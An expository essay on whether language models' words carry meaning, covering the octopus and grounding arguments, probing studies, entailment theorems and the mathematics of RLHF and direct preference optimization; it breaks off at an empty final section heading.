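# Human feedback and meaning in language models: what preference training adds to text prediction

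## Form, meaning and the question about human feedback

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text how to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it in other ways, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether the model's sentences mean anything or whether readers supply all the meaning. The best-known sceptical arguments concern the prediction stage. Human ratings complicate those arguments because the raters know what the words mean.

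### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* as P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this token becomes slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less. The training text often runs to trillions of words. To generate text, the model predicts a token, adds it to the end and uses the longer text as its next input.

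The product of this stage is a base model. It continues text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) connect this with the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in. The base model therefore does more than copy phrases. Still, everything it receives is text, or numbers computed from text, so it has access to the word "coconut" and the words around it but not to coconuts themselves.

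### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller built an argument on this fact in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The argument depends on two definitions, which Rhee (2026) restates in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on paper, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to get across.

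The argument from those definitions is that a language model in training receives only form, while meaning is a relation between form and something outside it. A learner that sees only form cannot work out what the form relates to, however many examples it sees, so training on form alone cannot teach meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the conclusion with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is superb at detecting patterns, and in time it learns accurately which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may read just like a friend's, but the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, and it may not even realize that the signals are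 a means of communication.

One of the two claims the story supports is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult, since it has no experience of the objects involved. They wrote that a system without access to speakers' intents would sooner or later use language differently from someone who has such intents. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this sort, and they rewrote the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The prediction looks wrong, but the evidence against it is less clear-cut than it seems, because ChatGPT and similar chatbots had already been trained on human ratings by then, so their answers did not show what a model can learn from form alone.

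The other claim is that even flawless replies would carry no meaning of the octopus's own. Better performance cannot refute this, because the octopus's replies in the rewritten story are already perfect. Whether the claim is true depends on what meaning is, and the argument on that point has hardly changed since 2020. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) repeats that models trained to predict strings have only form as input, and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. Bender also calls comparisons with children misleading, because children learn language in rich social interaction. That is a fair point about base models, which learn without people reacting to what they produce, but developers could at least partly supply those reactions.

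### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) raised a similar puzzle about how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning in their own right, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The ink marks in a book have parasitic meaning, since they mean something only because readers understand them.

Harnad gives the example of trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, and you never learn what any of them mean. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round, and considers the task difficult but perhaps possible. Cryptologists who decipher ancient languages do something similar, but they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. In the harder version, you must learn Chinese from the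 dictionary as your *first* language. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that this is the version that resembles a computer's position.

Harnad proposed tying the most basic symbols to the senses. For the word "horse", a system would need a sensory copy of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and a learned detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word attaches to the detector. Once enough words are tied to detectors in this way, descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z" can introduce new ones. Harnad suggested that neural networks would be good at learning the detectors.

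Language models are neural networks, but text-only ones receive no sensory input. They also process vectors, whereas the early rule-following AI programs that Harnad criticized processed discrete symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore speak of a vector grounding problem. They grant that vectors are less arbitrary than the old symbols, because patterns of actual usage shape them. But those patterns relate words only to other words, so on the face of it the vectors are no more connected to the world than the symbols were.

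### Five things people mean by "grounding"

Grounding is the usual name for whatever would connect a system's symbols to something other than more symbols. Researchers use the word for several different relations, and an argument that a model has one of them can easily be mistaken for an argument that it has another. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of these relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
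|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, with the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept with perceptions and movements | "Football" with the motion of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of the ball |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation with another's | A listener asks for a garbled remark again, until both know what was said |
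| Epistemic | Language with a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, looks up a patient's symptoms in its base of facts and rules about blood infections |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The dictionary already provides relational grounding. Sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own answer, looks more promising, but in the form shown in the table it links one internal representation to another. An inner picture of a horse needs a connection to horses just as much as the word does. If the picture is about horses because it resembles them, someone still has to explain how resemblance makes it about them. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), again treats referential grounding as the only essential kind. According to Rhee, it also considers a second sense of "sensorimotor", the direct contact of sensors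 with the world, and denies that reference requires such contact. People refer to Napoleon and to electrons without having perceived either.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant notion. Rhee has more reservations. Rhee argues that the usual metaphor, in which a word "hooks onto" a thing, suggests a single line from one word to one object, whereas we credit other people with reference because of a whole pattern of behaviour, in which they draw distinctions, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. Rhee adds that a language model could acquire reference only through relations between words, because human dealings with the world have left their traces in those relations. If that is right, relational grounding is insufficient by itself but still relevant.

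For Bender and Koller, what language models chiefly lack is communicative intent. Coelho Mollo and Millière set intent aside and ask about reference, which they regard as more basic. This difference affects the rest of the debate, because someone could accept everything Coelho Mollo and Millière say about reference and still hold, with Bender and Koller, that a model means nothing by its words because it is not trying to tell anyone anything.

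### Where human feedback comes in

The octopus argument applies to a learner that receives only form, and few of the systems people now talk to fit that description. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because a model first learned by predicting tokens, that is all it does. One problem with this inference is that it ignores the later training, which optimizes the model for something else.

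This section concerns one part of that later training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second network called the reward model learns from their comparisons to score any output, and developers train the language model to score well. RLHF seems to escape the octopus argument because the people who judge the outputs understand them and can sometimes check them against the facts. Their judgments then change the model's weights, which therefore no longer depend only on which words tend to follow which.

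Suppose a castaway on one of the islands asks for a catapult design and the octopus sends two. The castaway builds both, finds that one throws coconuts and the other falls apart, and signals back which was better. The octopus adjusts its habits accordingly. This is new, because an event on the beach has changed the octopus's replies, but the verdict still reached the octopus as another signal on the same cable.

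Whether this counts as an escape depends on which of two questions we ask. The first is whether feedback carries information about content, that is, about what the words say and whether that is true. The second is whether training on that feedback gives the learner meaning, so that its words or internal states are about something even if no one interprets them.

The catapult example shows how the answers can differ. If a third castaway who reads English found a record of the two designs and the verdict, she could learn from it which catapult works, so the feedback carries information about catapults. On Bender and Koller's view, the octopus has still only learned another pattern, that signals of one sort get a particular signal in return. It would now give better advice about catapults, but for the octopus the advice would still not be about catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière would dispute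 that last claim, because they think training can give internal states the function of carrying information about the world. The castaway's record cannot settle this dispute, which is about what makes a state mean something.

Some philosophers hold that words refer through chains of past use leading back to the things named, and that a model trained on human text may inherit those chains. If they are right, a base model's "Paris" could refer to Paris without any human feedback. An experiment showing that human ratings make a model more accurate is therefore evidence that the ratings carry information, but it is evidence about meaning only when combined with a theory of how such training relates to meaning.

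Accepting that language models have meaning would also commit one to less than it might appear. In a 2026 blog post that shares their paper's title, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, consciousness or any understanding of language. Rhee concedes even less, holding that if models refer at all, their reference is derived from human practice. Rhee distinguishes this from the meaning that Harnad allowed to the marks in a book, because the relations a trained model inherits from human language are causally active and help determine what it writes next.

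## What predicting text already teaches about meaning

To know what human ratings add, we need to know what a base model has already learned from text. The training score contains no term for truth, but base models still learn a fair amount of structure that matches the world and some of the relations between sentence meanings.

### What the loss rewards

For each token in the training text, the algorithm computes a number called the loss and adjusts the weights to make it smaller:

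loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01. Anything that helps the model predict the next token lowers its average loss, including knowledge of grammar, chemistry or how estate agents write. The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true or whether a reader found it useful.

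Take the popular belief that goldfish remember things for three seconds, when in fact they can remember for months. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the words "A goldfish's memory lasts three" appear a hundred times in the training text, followed 80 times by "seconds" and 20 times by "months". The lowest average loss goes to a model that copies these proportions, with 0.8 on "seconds" and 0.2 on "months":

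0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50

A better-informed model that put 0.95 on "months" and 0.05 on "seconds" would do far worse:

0.8 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 2.41

Training would push this second model towards the misconception. It would then answer "seconds" four times out of five, or every time if its users always took the most probable token. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) makes the general point that this kind of training does not detect when the likeliest continuation is false, so it does nothing to discourage that answer.

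The example slightly understates what prediction can learn, because it holds the context fixed. After "Marine biologists have shown that", the proportions might reverse, so a good predictor has to learn what biologists write as well as what appears on trivia pages. It may therefore contain the right answer without giving it by default. Repeated falsehoods in the text may also still reflect their writers' beliefs. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, note that a corpus can contain such falsehoods even if all its authors are sincere, because some may be mistaken.

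Language models also tend to favor probable text in tasks with one right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better, but their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is as text. GPT-4 had already been trained with human feedback, so that training had not removed the effect.

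### Colours and directions

Colour is a good test for knowledge of the world in a text-only model, because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. The colour space CIELAB gives each colour coordinates for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, and distances in it roughly match the differences people perceive. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the vectors that three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, produced for colour words. These older relatives of today's chatbots learned to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones.

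The researchers took the 18 most common colour terms from a study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They put each term into hundreds of template sentences about ordinary objects, so that differences in context could not explain the results. Then they checked whether terms with similar vectors named similar-looking colours. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking of pairs, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. When they shuffled the colours, the relation disappeared.

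So the match is real but modest, and much simpler methods achieve a good part of it. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. Plain counts of which words occur near each colour term reached 0.17. A second measure, which fitted a linear map from the vectors to the colour coordinates, also put the simple methods only slightly behind. People write about violet and lavender in similar ways, and even a simple method can detect this.

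In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a more demanding test to GPT-3, a large model from 2020. They showed it small grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled with directions such as "north" and "east", then asked it to label grids for directions missing from the examples. They also gave it colour names for some of the numerical codes that computers use for mixtures of red, green and blue light, and asked it to name others.

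The model might have memorized such codes from the web. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, so that "red" was paired with the wrong code but kept its relations to the other colours. A lost person who is told that east is north will conclude that west is south, and a model that has learned how the concepts relate should adapt in the same way. It should fail when the names are scrambled at random, because scrambling destroys those relations. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on terms absent from the examples, counting only its first answer.

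| Domain | True labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Accuracy was low throughout, even with generous scoring (for "deep tuscan red", the answer "red" counted as correct). But rotation barely reduced the model's accuracy, while scrambling reduced it a lot, which memorized codes cannot explain. On directions, the much smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing among the direction words.

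In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found little sign that newer models had moved closer to human colour vision than these older ones. They tested five text-only models from 2023 and 2024 on samples of 122 English colour descriptions. The match with CIELAB peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, then fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer. The scale differs from the earlier study's, but its maximum is also 1. In three of the five models, the match peaked in the initial word vectors, before any further processing by the network. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched several times better than those without one, such as "dull teal".

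Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colours rather than how colours look. That fits the good results from simple word counts in 2021. The fall in scores towards the output is weaker evidence, because the last layers help predict the next word, which need not relate to colour even after "bright red". The early layers also hold more information about colour than the low scores suggest, since a simple classifier using one of them could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

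### Places, dates and a board game

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's internal activity, without changing the model. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to look for representations of space and time in the text-only models Llama-2 and Pythia. According to Williams, the probes could recover locations and dates when the text mentioned landmarks or events. Activity along certain directions in the vector space followed chronological order, so an event from the middle of a period fell between earlier and later ones.

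A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. The best-known attempt to test for use involved the board game Othello, in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves with very few errors, and probes could read the colour of the discs on the board from its activity. The researchers then altered that activity so that the probe read a disc as flipped. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board.

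Changing the internal board changed the model's behaviour, which is much better evidence than a correlation. However, Othello is a favourable case, because a list of moves fixes the position of every disc and every move in the list really happened. English text omits most of the world and describes some of it incorrectly.

### Why a match does not settle reference

Williams argues that a model's internal map of colours or dates does not by itself show that its words are about colours and dates, so these findings don't directly answer the octopus argument. A structural match requires only some way of pairing internal states with outside things that preserves the pattern of relations, and such pairings are easy to find. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not be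 thinking about asteroids.

The way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" already mirrors the similarities between the colours, so a model that had learned only these patterns of use would still match colour space. The 2021 and 2026 results are what one would expect if this were happening, but they do not prove it.

Williams says a match can give a state its content only if the model's later processing also depends on the internal structure and the model's success depends on how well that structure fits the thing in question. Othello-GPT meets the first requirement, and there is some evidence that ordinary language models do too. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, isolated a vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector elsewhere could turn "China" into "Beijing", although in 37% of cases it had no effect.

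The second requirement is harder for a base model to meet, because the loss measures success against text. Where text and world agree, a structure that fits one also fits the other, so we can't tell from the model's success which fit matters. In the goldfish example, text and world differ, and the loss rewards matching the text. Williams still thinks text-only models may represent the world, depending on how we describe the tasks they perform.

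Quigley and Maynard (2026) warn in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that when an evaluator supplies the probe that translates a model's internal states into meanings, the probe is part of the measuring instrument, not the model. Someone who knew the colour coordinates had to fit the map from BERT's vectors to CIELAB. Crediting the model with that interpretation requires evidence that its own mechanisms use it.

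### What the theorems prove

William Merrill and various co-authors have approached the same dispute mathematically. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner studying a formal language, such as a programming language. The learner can ask a helper whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the helper always answers correctly. From these answers, the learner must build representations of the expressions that let a second program, without access to the helper, tell which expressions are equal in any context.

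The learner can succeed if every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that the helper marks as equal to the expression, and represents the expression by that string's position in the order. Two expressions then have the same value exactly when they are represented by the same position.

The learner can fail when values vary with context. Suppose each language in a family contains a hidden quantity M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and an expression that is true when n is less than M. The learner checks n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000 and finds the expression true each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, and then the expression would be false at n = 1,001. Checking a larger n leaves the same uncertainty about numbers above it, so no finite number of questions lets the learner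 handle every language in the family.

The theorem requires the learner to make no mistakes, and it assumes that values depend on the surrounding text and never on the state of the world. The paper states that it proves nothing about natural languages, though its authors expect a similar result for them. The theorem also seems to show less about grounding than the paper's title suggests. A learner with eyes and hands would fail too unless someone showed it M, because the difficulty is drawing an unlimited conclusion from limited evidence. Human feedback is also limited evidence, since raters give only finitely many verdicts.

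The 2022 paper has a more hopeful result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Suppose first that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Anyone who says "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so they are just as likely to say that next as to repeat themselves. They are less likely to say "One is orange", because only some of them believe it. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x).

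Nobody talks like that, so Merrill and colleagues prove a version for speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers do. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

where "stop" means that the text ends there. Each side compares adding y with saying nothing more. On the right, y merely repeats itself and tells the listener nothing. If the two sides are equal, y is just as redundant after x, so x must already have said it.

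This rule needs only probabilities of text, which a language model estimates. But it makes two strong assumptions, that the model has every probability exactly right and that listeners absorb everything the first time. The paper estimates that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training text. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. A model can generalize instead of counting, but the rule relies on strings like "I have a cat. I have a cat." People hardly ever write these, so a model can get their probabilities badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

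According to a later correction, the rule can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment. The same researchers also have a broader theorem that text probabilities determine any relation between meanings, as long as differences in meaning always affect what people write. The theorem does not provide a way to find the relation or establish whether any computer could.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the rule on real models and standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, but mostly in the wrong direction, because entailed sentences were more probable than the theory predicted. People repeat and summarize what they have said, as when a restaurant reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added "Not an orange- a lemon." In the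 corpora the researchers checked, at least one sentence in a thousand was entailed by the text just before it, compared with at most roughly one in a hundred thousand for Grice's ideal speakers.

With its sign reversed, the test worked better in models that predicted text better, and it improved during the training of Pythia, which never received human ratings. Prediction alone therefore teaches something about entailment. But the researchers needed sentence pairs already labelled by people to find out which direction of the scores indicated entailment. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a model could detect that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without either sentence being about cats for the model, unless one holds that meaning consists of such inferences.

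### Feedback already in the text

Text and feedback overlap, because in much ordinary writing people judge other writing or report how something turned out. A beer reviewer who mentions lemon is reporting what they tasted. Web pages also contain corrections, marked exam answers and forum threads in which someone reports that a suggested repair worked.

Unit tests are an especially clear example from computer code. Programmers write these short programs to run a piece of code and assert what the result should be. They tend to write assertions that will pass, so a reader who sees "assert x == 3" after "x = 3" can learn something about what the first line does. Merrill and colleagues built their 2021 model around such assertions, which they describe as a form of implicit grounding inside text. A base model that has read millions of them has already received a lot of secondhand evidence from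 outside language.

However, the loss only trains the model to predict these verdicts. Suppose a forum user asks how long a goldfish remembers, another answers, "Three seconds," and a third replies, "Wrong, it's months." Training makes the first answer more probable after the question, and the correction more probable after the first answer. The model learns what a mistake looks like and how people respond to it, which is information about content, but it does not become less likely to make the mistake when someone asks the same question.

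One could write a rater's judgment, "the second answer is better than the first", into the training text along with both answers. A base model would learn to predict the judgment, whereas RLHF uses the same information to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. RLHF can also apply such judgments to answers the model wrote itself.

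## How a human comparison changes a model

The best-documented early example of RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to reproduce those answers (supervised fine-tuning). Contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers, with no person involved.

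Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this recipe the foundation of modern RLHF, although developers now run many more rounds and mix in other kinds of training.

### What the raters saw

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that compared their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with the researchers' own. Customers wrote four-fifths of the prompts in the ranking data, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor read between four and nine outputs, such as different summaries of a news article about parrots. The contractor scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed, and OpenAI used only this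 ranking to train the reward model.

The raters had not asked the customers' questions, so they had to work out from the prompt what the user wanted. OpenAI told them to skip a task if the user's intent was very unclear.

Raters were instructed to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions changed during the project. Ouyang and colleagues print an excerpt from the version used for the final evaluation. It defines a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention, which includes writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful output gives accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the output should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." In this version, truthfulness and harmlessness normally outrank helpfulness, unless one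 output is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes are low. In borderline cases, raters should ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

While the raters were producing the training data, however, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues write that the other two were what they really cared about, but that prioritising them in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request. The raters whose judgments changed the model therefore followed different priorities from those in the printed excerpt. This hardly matters for a simple factual question, because a false answer is also unhelpful. It could matter a lot when a user wants something false, such as a persuasive essay in favour of a mistaken claim.

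### Why a verdict depends on content

Suppose a rater is shown the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and has to choose between the replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Both are fluent, with the same grammar and tone, so the rater has to know the answer or guess. If the Australian government moved to Sydney next year, the sentences would stay the same, but a well-informed rater would choose the other one. A third reply, "The capital of New Zealand is Wellington", is fluent and true but loses because it does not answer the question, and the rater has to understand the question to see that.

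Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. The verdict here depends on both the two sentences and the world, so it carries information that the sentences do not contain. Ordinary text also depends on the world, since most people who write about Canberra know something about it, but a verdict is about a particular answer, usually one that a model wrote.

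Raters can make many judgments without checking facts about the world. Of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, 46% asked for a piece of writing, 11% asked for ideas and only 15% were questions with answers to look up or extract. For example, one prompt asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A rater has to know what the words mean to tell whether a story does this, but doesn't need to look anything up.

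The judgments were also noisy. Raters agreed about 73% of the time, and OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. Some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste, and some must reflect mistakes.

The reward model lacks the rater's access to Australia and has to predict the rater's verdict from the text of the prompt and the output. What it learned about Canberra from earlier text can help, but so can other features that tend to accompany the answers raters prefer, such as a confident tone.

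### From verdicts to scores

To build the reward model, OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion weights and replaced its last layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that gives a single number. This number is the reward, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects rewards to choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

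Suppose the answer "Canberra" has a reward of 2, "Sydney" has 0, and an irrelevant reply has −1. The formula predicts that raters will choose Canberra over Sydney 88% of the time, and Sydney over the irrelevant reply 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs in each ranking:

loss = −log P(raters prefer the winner to the loser)

If a person chooses the Canberra answer and the reward model already scores it 2 higher than the Sydney answer, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the Sydney answer scores 2 higher. This is the same kind of loss that trains a base model, except that it uses the probability of a person's choice instead of the probability of the next token.

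The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question would not change its predictions. So when all the answers are false, the least bad one still gets the highest reward, and the ranking doesn't show that it is false. The differences also measure how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. A spelling mistake lowers an answer's reward as much as a dangerous error does if 95% of raters mark down each.

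A reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has rated. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could also predict the choices of new raters. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 70% of those made by new raters. They could hardly have scored much higher, since the raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Their accuracy was similar for both sets of raters, which suggests that they had learned something the raters had in common, though all the raters worked from the same instructions.

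### From scores to answers

In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers with high rewards become more probable. It tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over all the answers the trained model might give, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. A larger β penalizes the model more for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it trained on, and without a penalty the language model might settle on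 a single high-scoring answer and lose its variety.

If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best choice would be

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities for that question add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues introduce the problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. A good language model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. The capital of Australia is a plausible example, because many people think it is Sydney. Suppose the starting model says Sydney with a probability of 0.5 and Canberra with 0.4, and gives an irrelevant reply the rest of the time. With the rewards above and β = 1, the formula gives these results:

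| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 2 | 2.96 | 0.85 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Irrelevant reply | 0.10 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty keeps the probability of Canberra below 1. A model that always answered Canberra would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net score of 1.08. The mixture in the table has a lower average reward, 1.68, but its penalty is only 0.43, so its net score is higher, at 1.25.

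The result can also be expressed as odds. The starting model's odds of answering Canberra rather than Sydney were 0.8 to 1, and the raters' odds of preferring Canberra are 7.4 to 1 (88% against 12%). With β = 1, multiplying these gives the trained model's odds, 5.9 to 1. A smaller β gives the raters more influence, because the formula raises their odds to the power 1/β. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which would raise 7.4 to the power 50, and the trained model would almost never answer Sydney. RLHF can therefore turn a clear majority among raters into near certainty, whereas a base model trained on text in which 88% of writers said Canberra would still give another answer 12% of the time.

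Real training only approximates this optimum. A network uses the same weights for every question, so it can't set the probabilities for each one separately, and a change that favours Canberra may also affect its answers about Brazil. The formula multiplies the starting probability, so any answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero.

If the raters wrongly believe that the capital is Sydney, Sydney gets the reward of 2 and Canberra gets 0. The same calculation then raises Sydney from 0.5 to 0.89 and lowers Canberra to 0.10. Sydney ends up slightly more probable than Canberra did when the raters were right, because Sydney started ahead. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so all of the new sensitivity to Australia comes from what the raters know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of InstructGPT's developers, describes this weakness more generally in the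 abstract of his talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023). He calls RLHF "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual one. In this example, the chain runs from the fact to the rater's belief, then to the verdict, the reward and the answer, and the error enters at the first step, where the rater's belief is wrong.

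### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the formula for the optimum backwards. If the new probabilities depend on the rewards, then the rewards follow from the probabilities:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Z is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible answer to the question. But Z is the same for all those answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. In the Australian example, the logarithm is 0.75 for Canberra and −1.25 for Sydney. The difference is 2, the same as the gap between the original rewards.

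Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes this expression into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β × log(new / starting probability of the winner) − β × log(new / starting probability of the loser))

Here σ is the function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers can now train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They don't need a separate KL penalty either, because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the starting model's probabilities in the loss already serve that purpose.

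Each comparison makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, but it has less effect if the model already favours the winner. At first, each verdict for Canberra changes the model with a strength of 0.5. By the time the reward gap implied by the model's probabilities reaches 2, that strength has dropped to 0.12, while a verdict for Sydney has a strength of 0.88 in the opposite direction. If 88% of the verdicts are for Canberra, the combined effects of the two kinds of verdict cancel at this gap, and the model stops changing. RLHF would reach the same point at its optimum.

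The formula also shows why a comparison can train a model so precisely. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are identical up to the last word, so the shared part cancels in the subtraction and the loss depends only on the choice of city. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct sentence would also train the model to produce the opening words, "The capital of Australia is", which are unrelated to the fact. However, most real pairs also differ in length, tone and layout, and a single verdict on two long answers does not show which sentence decided it.

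According to Lambert, DPO had little visible impact until late 2023, when developers found that it needed smaller training steps. It then became common in openly available models. Lambert adds that methods based on reinforcement learning have continued to prevail, despite being harder to run. One difference is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score a language model's new answers as the model changes.

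### How little the rankings contain

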